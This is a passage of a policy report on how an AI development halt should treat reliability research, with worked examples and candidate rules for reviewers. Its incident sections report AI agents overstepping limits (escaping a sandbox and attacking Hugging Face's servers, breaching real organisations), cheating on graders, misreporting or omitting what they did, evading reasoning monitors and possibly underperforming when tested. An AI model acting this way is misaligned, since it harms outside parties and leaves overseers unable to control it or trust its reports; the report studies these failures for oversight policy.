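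2. Does it work on research tasks? The reviewer should ask for tests on coding and experiments, even if the team has only customer service in mind. Training on one supplier's invoice layout is unlikely to transfer, while a reward for honest confidence might.
3. How much human help does it replace there? The team should report how often people intervene in long research tasks, with and without the method.
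4. Can a program already check the work? If so, the company may be leaving the agents alone already, and the method will add little.
5. Does the developer receive records from customers, and may it train on them?
6. What limits research at the company now? If chips are the limit, saving researchers' time may not speed up progress. Under a cap, the reviewer should ask what the company will do with any computing power that the cap frees.

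A small software firm could answer these questions about its invoice agent in a page, because it has no research agents, its customers keep their records, and its training covers only invoices. If a frontier developer trained its coding agent to flag doubtful work in the same way, the reviewer would need to see how much less its researchers intervened and what they did with the time saved.

The answers can change once a team publishes its method, because a frontier developer can then copy it. Testing the method on research tasks before publication is better than assuming that every published method will reach research agents, which would treat nearly all reliability research as a threat to the halt. If the method helps only with invoices, publishing it gives a frontier developer little that would help its research.

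## Judging how much risk reliability work removes

When a method could be used on research agents, the reviewer has to weigh its effect on development against the harm it prevents. Several incidents in 2026, in which agents went beyond their instructions, give an idea of how large that harm is.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July were taking a cybersecurity test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they went looking for the answers and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

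The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they thought the grader checked how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not, so days of attacks on another company added nothing to their scores.

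OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour. Reliability methods bear on all of them, though unevenly.

| Pattern | Reliability work that bears on it | What OpenAI is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to earn a higher score | Scope training, in part | Graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished |
| Persisting with seemingly impossible tasks | Training to abstain or stop | Rewards for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping |
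| Communicating with other agents without permission | Scope training | Stronger isolation, and training to keep to the original task and permissions |
| Adopting goals from other agents | Instruction ranking | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |

Cheating is the risk that reliability work reduces least. An agent can exploit a flawed test without leaving its permitted area, and training on that test rewards the exploit. OpenAI found that complex cheating attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Training had reinforced the behaviour, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat on the cybersecurity test.

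Some protection needs no new training. In a test OpenAI built later, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, when it ran inside ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. Training seems to help too. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases in a test the company designed and ran itself, while the GPT-6 Astra model never did. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits changes throughout training, from the pre-training data to the grading, so a reviewer can't attribute the drop to any one reliability method.

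Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Misconfiguring a test is a human mistake, and scope training can't make up for it if the agent has no sign that a target is real, though it can help an agent that sees such a sign to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that ordinary users were also affected, with OpenAI finding more than 50 instances of its agents posting images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites.

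### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back and replaced

In these incidents, the developer responded only after the agents had done the damage. OpenAI caught its next problem before release. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

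According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain described how hard it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Both count as reliability to a user, since an agent that gives up halfway is no more dependable than one that oversteps. OpenAI's advice to developers who use the model's successor aims for both. As Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* explains, developers should tell the model to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions, and to ask before it does anything irreversible or when the scope changes significantly.

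OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Better scope-keeping probably helped make the release possible, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates its effect.

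The case supports both sides of the argument over reliability work, because the same training would make GPT-6.1 safer and let OpenAI sell it. Critics made a similar complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop it, argued in 2023 that its benefits for safety research outweighed a modest effect on the pace of commercial AI.

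How much risk the Astra fix removed depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. If the company would have released GPT-6.1 anyway, the fix spared users an agent that oversteps and misreports. But OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back, so without the fix its customers would have kept using GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Those tests therefore show no reduction in risk for customers compared with keeping the older model. Meanwhile, OpenAI gained a product that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model at that level it has released outside the company.

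The benefit is probably larger inside the company, where agents work before any release. The agents in the July break-in were all running in internal evaluations.

A halt would leave existing models in use, so its drafters would also have to decide whether "existing" means trained or released. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, for example, the model had been trained but no customer had it. If "existing" means trained, a company could spend the halt making its unreleased models reliable enough to sell.

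### Random errors and wrong goals

One argument against treating reliability work as safety work is that it removes random errors but doesn't stop an agent from consistently pursuing a wrong goal. If the invoice agent sometimes enters a wrong amount, and a different one each time, voting across runs can correct it. But suppose training rewarded the agent for clearing its queue, and it approves every doubtful invoice. Voting changes nothing because every run gives the same result, and the agent would get a perfect score for outcome consistency.

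Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. Their title refers to the idea that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when every mistake is random.

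The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about how a model would behave in risky situations, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a task's checks each attempt passed, to compare attempts in detail.

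Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more random. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

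The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there consistently.

When o4-mini answered each science question 320 times, averaging the answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If an agent's error is 1.0 and 0.6 of it is variance, averaging six attempts cuts the variance to 0.1 and the total error to 0.5. More attempts cannot bring the total below 0.4, which is the bias. Averaging is also impractical for many agent tasks because actions such as payments cannot be undone and retried.

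Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal. If they are right, reliability work would deal with most of the failures on long, difficult jobs. But every task on which they measured bias had a well-defined target, and they think their training goals were not badly specified. They worry that bias would dominate where goals are badly specified, and conclude that research on reward hacking (another name for the cheating in July) becomes relatively more important. They also tested models from 2025, which were much less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

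The July incident has elements of both kinds of error. Agents kept seeking the same forbidden answers for days, which does not look random. They also interfered with one another, and some refused to take part.

The objection holds for voting and repeated attempts, but some reliability work changes what an agent consistently does. Scope training, for example, aims to remove an agent's bias toward exceeding its authority, and instruction ranking aims to remove a bias toward obeying whoever wrote last. A reviewer should ask whether a method reduces bias, variance or both, and can test this by running the agent 30 times on each task, as Hägele and colleagues did, before and after training.

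That measurement would be less reliable if the model behaved differently when tested. OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Transformer quotes the company as conceding that, if GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* treats some of the model's better behaviour as a warning sign. That seems too strong as a general rule, because successful training would also produce good behaviour. Still, a fall from 48% to 0% on a developer's own test is weaker evidence than the same fall in ordinary use would be.

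### When people stop checking

Even if a method makes an agent fail less, more of its errors may get through, because people check dependable systems less. Suppose a firm enters 10,000 invoices a year and the agent gets 5% wrong. A bookkeeper who checks every entry and catches 90% of the errors lets 50 through. A better agent that gets 1% wrong makes 100 errors. The bookkeeper would let ten through with the same care, but all 100 would get through if the bookkeeper stopped checking. Fewer errors get through than before only if the bookkeeper still catches more than half of them.

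The effect is well established for older kinds of automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for faults. The volunteers missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed the failures well. A bookkeeper who trusts the agent to get on with other work is in a similar position to the volunteers who had several tasks.

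Evidence on AI agents is less direct. People reviewed a smaller share of code changes at the company that He and colleagues followed, but overload explains that at least as well as trust does. OpenAI may have relied too heavily on its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain its agents. It had tested and validated the sandbox, and it did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the July evaluations, although those monitors already covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents.

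Firms can limit the problem without making agents worse. They can check a random sample of the entries the agent was sure about, as some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study do. They can also plant known errors among the entries and count how many the bookkeeper catches. In the example above, a catch rate below half would mean that the firm's better agent lets more errors through than the old one did.

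Automatic monitors don't depend on a person staying attentive, and OpenAI says its current ones would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved these monitors using what it had learned from that incident, so they would probably do less well against a new kind of failure. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

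Rarer failures can also cost more each, since a firm may by then have given up the staff or skills needed to fix them. The checking calculation assumes a fixed cost per error, so a reviewer who expects that cost to rise should rerun it with a higher figure.

### Small failures as warnings

Visible failures can also prompt people to act before something worse happens. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". According to its *Path to Astra*, the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks, strengthened its controls and held back some larger runs for longer. Engadget reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have called for an industry-wide slowdown, and that Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI training new models without independent oversight. If agents had kept to their tasks all summer, there would have been less support for a slowdown, and perhaps for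 a halt.

But earlier, smaller failures did not lead OpenAI to prevent the break-in. An agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed such behaviour in late May. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know about the message board or what it meant. They had the affected service repaired, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This history rests largely on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked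 Hugging Face* (2026).

Reliability work can be harmful if it prevents small failures but not serious ones, because small failures warn people of problems they could fix. Suppose agents cause 50 small failures for every serious one, and each small failure has a 5% chance of making someone fix the underlying problem. The chance of a fix before the serious failure is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A method that prevents 90% of the small failures but no serious ones leaves five warnings and lowers that chance to about 23%. A method that cuts both kinds tenfold still leaves 50 warnings for each serious failure, so the chance stays at about 92%. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence on severe failures as well as the total.

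Training for honest reports has the opposite effect because it gives people more warnings. If GPT-6.1 had described its own actions accurately, the user would have seen failures that its inaccurate accounts would have hidden. GPT-6.2's omissions count against it here, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

Developers can learn from a flawed agent without leaving it in public use. They can keep a copy of the model from before the reliability training, test both versions in isolation and give the agency a record of the failures. This would preserve much of the information without harming customers or outside companies, but it would not preserve the public alarm. Supporters of a halt who rely on that alarm would be asking other people to bear the damage that causes it.

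### Which risks a halt is meant to prevent

The value of preventing a failure depends on the purpose of the agreement. Supporters of AI restrictions worry about several harms, and reliability work reduces some and increases others.

| Risk | Reliability work that reduces it | Reliability work that may increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, where people can't direct or stop an AI | Training to keep within scope, rank instructions, stop safely and report honestly | Voting and long-task training, which would make an agent with a wrong goal more effective |
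| Misuse by people with harmful aims | Ranking the developer's rules above the user's; separating commands from untrusted data | Anything that makes an agent more dependable for a criminal who controls it |
| Accidents | Calibration, abstention, checking and voting | Any gain that leads firms to give agents much more work |
| Job loss | None | Any deployment-enabling gain |

Instruction following shows why a drafter shouldn't assume that every reliability improvement reduces these risks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*, GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of especially hard prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. But OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, which made them easier to misuse until OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they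 refuse.

To estimate accident risk, the reviewer needs to know how many tasks agents will do as well as how often they fail. If a method cuts failures per task tenfold and firms then give agents 20 times as many tasks, total failures double. The extra tasks may replace work that people did badly, so the fair comparison is with the errors people would have made on the same tasks.

Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI agreement to prevent superintelligence, so its main concern is loss of control. Preventing bookkeeping errors does almost nothing for that purpose, and neither does preventing job losses that existing models could cause anyway. A reviewer applying the agreement would therefore give the invoice agent's flagging method little credit for safety. The method also needs little credit to be justified, because it poses almost no danger to the halt.

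Reliability work's net effect on risk is hardest to judge when a frontier developer trains its research agents to stay within scope. These are the agents whose escape would matter most, so the training directly addresses the risk of losing control. But it also gives the developer a reason to supervise them less and assign them more of the work on the next model.

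## Choosing a rule and applying it to example projects

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about that case, so an agency needs a rule that it can apply to every application. A drafter has five main options. The agency can go by the purpose a team states, the measured gain in general capability, the effect on deployment, the judgment of reviewers who examine borderline cases, or a list of permitted methods. These five projects show where the options lead to different decisions:

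1. A frontier developer trains its best model to abstain when it is probably wrong.
2. A university group trains a confidence estimator for an existing model and leaves the model itself frozen, meaning unchanged.
3. A frontier developer trains the agents that its own researchers use to keep within scope.
4. A software firm builds a scaffold that runs a small model several times on each step of a job and takes a vote.
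5. A frontier developer uses reinforcement learning to train agents on machine learning experiments that would take a person days, and files the project as reliability work.

### Exempting research by its purpose

The simplest rule restricts capability research, exempts safety research, and lets each team state which kind it is doing. This rule takes almost no effort to administer. A calibration researcher knows before starting whether the project is restricted, and a developer can fix a dangerous agent without waiting for permission.

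Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Alignment, security and safety work may continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt.

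All five projects would pass, including the long research tasks. The developer wouldn't have to lie, because it could sincerely want agents that finish experiments more often. Any skill an agent lacks makes it fail at something, and a team can describe any failure as unreliability.

A drafter could penalise false statements. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that their organisation is doing no restricted research. He models this on the American law that requires chief executives to certify financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. He expects the measure to do little against a highly competent adversary, and it would not stop a team that sincerely calls its work safety research but produces a more capable model anyway.

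### Restricting research by its measured effect on capability

Measuring general capability before and after a project, against a control run, makes the label irrelevant and tests most directly for what a halt is meant to prevent. Its main weakness is that the reviewer gets the result only after the team has trained the more capable model. The agency can stop the team from using that model, but the team still knows how to make another.

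Testing the method on a small model first would help, but small tests can mislead in both directions. Scher cites practitioners who find that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. Scale-dependent methods work only at larger scale, so one could look harmless in a pilot and still raise capability in a frontier model.

Small gains also add up. Suppose the agency ignores any gain in task success below 3 percentage points. If a developer runs ten projects in a year and each adds 2 points, all ten pass and the model ends up 20 points better. The limit should apply to the total gain since the halt began, so the agency has to keep a copy of the original model, or at least its full test results, for comparison.

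### Restricting research by its effect on deployment

Under this rule, the agency would restrict a method if it made unsupervised use worthwhile for many firms. People who worry mainly about job loss might favour this rule, as might people who expect more agents to cause more accidents. The treaty draft comes close to it if "efficiency of use" has its ordinary meaning.

The rule would discourage effective safety work. Scope training makes agents safer, so firms become willing to run them unsupervised. A team would have a better chance of approval if its method made agents only a little safer and left them too erratic to run without a person overseeing them. The rule would also restrict much ordinary product engineering, even though a halt lets people keep using existing models.

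The rule also covers frontier development poorly. If "deployment" means sales to customers, the rule would miss the project that matters most to a halt, because agents trained on long research tasks might never leave the company. A drafter can fix this by counting only use in AI research, but the reviewer then has to trace how research agents contribute to better models, and the rule no longer addresses deployment more broadly.

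### Reviewing borderline work

The agency could instead require teams to register their plans and have reviewers decide unclear cases. Scher cites two American precedents, the boards that review research on human subjects and the approval process for clinical trials. He sees the main benefit as keeping teams from doing restricted research by accident. Teams also couldn't excuse a later violation as an accident, because it would mean either that the agency misclassified the plan or that the team bypassed the process.

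The number of staff needed to review research plans depends on how long each review takes. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. If 20,000 of them each filed two plans a year, and each plan took two hours to read, the agency would need about 50 full-time reviewers. If each plan took a week, it would need about 1,000. Automated screening could handle the easy cases, but Scher concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and a faster process does not change that.

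Secrecy is harder to solve. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that within one country, a neutral regulator could review companies' plans, much as regulators certify aircraft and drugs. No neutral party exists between rivals such as the United States and China. If an international body employed Chinese staff, American officials would probably assume that any method they submitted to it would reach Chinese developers. The problem is smaller for the many reliability methods that researchers have already published, such as the reward for honest confidence.

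The drafter also has to define "borderline", or every project will go to review. Most of the difficult cases would be caught by sending a project to review if it changes the weights of a frontier model or plans to use its method on agents that do AI research. The agreement should also state what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an overworked agency will approve dangerous projects, and if silence counts as refusal, harmless projects will stop.

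### Permitting only listed methods

MIRI's proposal applies a list of approved techniques to permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP, but an agreement could apply such a list to all training. An inspector would then only have to compare the training code with the list, without predicting what a method will do or guessing at anyone's motives.

The list would block safe new methods until the agency approved them, and it could allow dangerous projects because they use established methods. For example, developers already use reinforcement learning with programs as graders for both instruction ranking and long research tasks. If the list names only the algorithm, it permits both uses. Each entry should therefore also specify the tasks, the graders and the maximum computation.

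Some people would ban any system that still works well after researchers copy it into another field. This rule would protect narrow applications, but it doesn't suit reliability work, because a reward for honest confidence can be useful in medicine, law and bookkeeping without teaching a model anything about those fields.

### What the time is for

Every rule will misclassify some projects, and people disagree about which mistakes are worse. Much of that disagreement arises because they expect to use the time a halt would provide in different ways.

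The MIRI team thinks that alignment is probably hard and that a halt might have to last a long time. Because a missed breakthrough could end the halt early, they lean towards a broad definition of restricted research. They have admitted, though, in discussion of their draft, that they lack good answers about the details of Article VIII. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment later. Under that plan, halting most calibration research too would lose little.

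Critics of the MIRI draft think that banning AI research would badly slow alignment research. If alignment turns out to be solvable within a few years, the lost work could decide the outcome. These critics would rather find out which studies are safe and run them on the most capable models that people can control. Defenders of the draft reply that safety researchers could ask the international body for exceptions. That would probably work for a well-known team with a large project, but a small group with a new idea might give up before getting an answer.

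Carlsmith takes a position between these. He supports strong efforts to restrain AI development, but he thinks the time gained should mainly go to alignment research on real AI systems, and he would allow development to resume in stages as safety cases improve. He also doubts that countries can keep verifying limits on algorithms for decades. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth catches up in about four and a half. A halt may therefore last only a few years, which is a reason to use that time for alignment research.

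These views lead to the same answer on the long research tasks, which raise capability and speed up later research. They differ most on scope training for research agents. Carlsmith's view implies that prohibiting it would be a serious loss, because whether agents stay within their authorisation is close to the central problem of alignment. Someone who expects no useful alignment work from current systems would mainly see a developer getting better research agents.

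### The rules applied

| Project | Stated purpose | Measured capability | Effect on deployment | Review of borderline work | Listed methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training, frontier model | Allow | Allow if the control run shows no gain | Restrict if firms would stop checking | Review, probably approve | Allow only if listed |
| Confidence estimator, frozen model | Allow | Allow | Restrict if it ranks answers well | No review needed | Allow if the list covers only changes to the main model |
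| Scope training, research agents | Allow | Allow if the control run shows no gain | Restrict if internal use counts | Review, approve with conditions | Allow only if listed |
| Voting scaffold, small model | Allow | Depends on the size of the task | Restrict if the work becomes dependable enough | Review only if it runs research tasks | Outside a list of training methods |
| Long research tasks, frontier model | Allow | Restrict | Allow if only sales count | Review, probably refuse | Allow if the list names only the algorithm |

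Three of the rules work well in sequence, though no single rule gets all five projects right. A list can first clear known methods used on named tasks. A capability test can then decide most other projects that change a frontier model's weights. Finally, reviewers can examine anything that will run on research agents, even if it passed the earlier steps. They can use a project's stated purpose and its effect on deployment to judge how much it is worth, but neither should decide the case.

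**Abstention training.** The capability and deployment rules give different results because abstention training makes a model more useful to firms without making it better at the task. The reviewer should ask the team to test the trained model, the control and the starting model twice, once with permission to abstain and once with an instruction to answer everything. The second run shows whether training increased the number of questions the model can answer correctly. If it didn't, and the trained model abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong, the agency should approve the project. If the model is very large, the team may still need to use a listed method under the MIRI agreement.

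Only the deployment rule would stop the confidence estimator project. The reviewer can confirm that the model is frozen by comparing a digital fingerprint of its weights before and after the project. The remaining danger is that a developer later uses the estimator's scores as the reward for training a model on unlabeled questions. Approval should therefore cover using the estimator to flag doubtful answers and require a new application for any training that uses its scores.

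A capability test would show little about scope training, because the important change is in how much work researchers hand over to agents. The reviewer should ask for paired tests with and without stated limits, results on severe violations, and logs of how often people intervene in long research tasks. The agency could then approve the training on condition that the company keeps its existing monitoring and doesn't give the agents more research to do. This would preserve most of the safety benefit and remove much of the acceleration, but it is the hardest condition to enforce, since people tend to check less once an agent stops making visible mistakes.

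**The voting scaffold.** The result of the capability rule depends on whether it is applied to single steps or whole jobs. Because a halt is meant to stop advances at the frontier, the best comparison is with the strongest system that existed before the scaffold. If the small model with voting only matches what larger models could already do, the project lowers the cost of an existing capability, and the agency can allow it. If it finishes jobs that no earlier system could, the reviewer should treat the gain as a new capability, even though each vote is on a simple step. The firm should report success rates by step and by job, the cost of each job, and any results on coding or research.

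**Long research tasks.** The purpose rule fails completely here, and so does a carelessly written list. The reviewer should demand the full set of tasks, the grading code, the control run, and scores on capability benchmarks that the team has not seen. With a trillion-weight model, the run would probably also exceed the post-training limit in both later drafts, though the developer could shrink the run. If the team resubmits the project with tasks that its agents already solve half the time, training would mostly make the agents more reliable, and the project might pass the capability test. The agency should still refuse it while the tasks are research tasks, because more reliable research agents would speed up development of the next model.

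### Limits that avoid defining research

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would slow frontier development without making anyone classify projects. They affect reliability work all the same.

| Limit | Abstention or scope training | Estimators and voting | Training on long research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of computing power | Fits within the published share or the small free share | Use by customers counts towards the minimum | Same as abstention training |
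| Perplexity cap | No effect | No effect | No effect unless another measurement detects the gain |
| Waiting period | Little direct effect | No effect | Delays use of the resulting model if it is significantly more capable |
| Inference-only chips | Possible only where training chips remain | Little effect | Possible only where training chips remain |

**Shares of computing power.** In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed minimum shares for how American developers spend their computing power, for example 70% on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish all code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so they would have little reason to put valuable capability research there. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether that work was really about safety.

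Most reliability work would do well under this plan. As part of the published share, a developer could train its model to abstain, and other companies would get the method free. A voting scaffold that customers use would help the developer meet the 70% minimum, since it runs the model several times on each step. But publication also spreads methods that improve research agents, and a developer may be willing to give away a method if it benefits from that method sooner than its rivals do.

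The unpublished 5% is also enough for a large reliability run. A developer with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for unpublished work. At the speed used in the earlier estimates, those chips could complete the long-task training run of 1.3 × 10²³ operations in about seven hours. The experiments leading up to that run would take much more computing time, so the limit would slow the research without stopping it.

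Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capability, perhaps with Epoch's index, and tighten the shares if progress continued too fast. The government should run each benchmark task several times. If it runs each task only once, an agent that solves the same tasks more consistently looks more capable, and its developer could lose computing power for making it more dependable.

**Perplexity caps.** The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross them until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He did not say what the first limit should be. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company,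 backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

To compute perplexity, researchers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token before seeing it. If the text has N tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

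An estimator or a voting scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so the system becomes more reliable while the model's perplexity stays the same. Later training can't change the figure either if regulators measure it right after pretraining. Even if they measure the finished model, training that improves reliability may barely change perplexity, because perplexity averages over every token and an agent's reliability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether the model answers or abstains, and training raises the probability of the right choice from 1% to 99%. The average in the formula changes by ln 99 / 10,000, or about 0.0005, and a perplexity of 4 falls to about 3.998. Such decisions are probably even rarer in ordinary text.

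The same reasoning applies to long-task training, so it matters whether the "other measurements" include success on long tasks. If they do, improvements from voting and steadier agents would count towards the cap. If they don't, a developer could keep improving its research agents without approaching the cap.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Pachocki has acknowledged that companies also calculate perplexity differently. One likely reason is that models split text into tokens differently. If two models give a passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −200, a model that splits it into 125 tokens has a perplexity of about 5.0, while one that splits it into 150 has about 3.8. A drafter can remove this difference by requiring every company to divide the logarithm by the number of characters instead of tokens and to use the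 same secret test text.

Under OpenAI's plan, a company would move up to the next level by showing that it had protected itself against the risks at that level. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing, and training a model to report its own actions honestly could help a company pass it. A reliability project that doesn't affect perplexity could then give a developer permission to build a more capable model, so the agency should check the claimed improvement in monitoring as strictly as it would check a capability gain.

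**Waiting periods.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and suggests legislation to slow development. It would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable frontier model may help to improve its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. An agency could extend the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, compared with about two weeks for Anthropic's 14-day wait. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. He would prefer a longer wait and caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

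Reliability work fits awkwardly into this rule because the wait starts only when capability rises significantly. If a developer made an existing model far more dependable without adding to its abilities, it could use the improved model for research the same day. That gap matters if unreliability is what keeps researchers from giving models more experiments.

A version of the rule based on a model's age would have the opposite problem. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If scope training restarts that waiting period, a company that fixes a dangerous fault in its research agents can't use them until the period ends, so it may leave the fault alone. The rule could let a retrained model keep its old date if the capability test shows no gain and the number of human interventions in research tasks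 hasn't fallen much.

**Inference-only chips.** In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would phase out training-capable chips in favour of inference-only ones. Two of them told Nautilus that the new chips would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training.

This limit would change reliability work more than any of the others. Prompts, voting, checking and CaMeL all work with a fixed model, so firms could still make agents more dependable through the scaffold. They could also train a simple estimator on an ordinary computer, but abstention and scope training would largely stop. The authors' article in Mint mentions chips with an approved model's weights built into the circuits. A firm could correct a fault in such a model only by changing the scaffold or buying new chips. The authors also suggest internationally governed preserves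 where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared research. Scope training seems a good candidate for these preserves, since a model's faults would otherwise remain in the chips for years.

### What inspectors could check

The rule also needs a way to check that developers are following it. Of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists, the most useful for reliability work is probably automated review of training code. A declared developer would submit the code for each run on a monitored cluster, and software would flag new methods without revealing the company's secrets to human inspectors. This suits a rule based on a list. Someone would have to check that the software examined the code that actually ran and that nobody had tricked it.

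Monitoring the chips is much cruder. Power draw and memory use might distinguish training a model from running one, but Scher warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way. Two reinforcement learning runs with the same model could look almost identical from outside even if one teaches it to abstain and the other teaches it to carry out experiments, so inspectors would also have to see the training data. Scher says that there are methods for proving which data a model was trained on but that they are not ready for use.

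Voting scaffolds need another kind of check, because they involve no training. Classifiers could scan models' inputs and outputs and flag agents doing AI research. Many companies already use classifiers to detect prohibited uses. But an outside inspector would find it much harder to confirm that a company applied them to everything it ran, and users could disguise research as something harmless.

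Independent tests of models could reveal unexplained gains. If a company had done no capability research for a year and its model suddenly improved, inspectors would have a reason to look further. Scher thinks test results can't be definitive, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. When a company works on reliability, inspectors should run each task many times so that steadier performance doesn't trigger an investigation into new skills.

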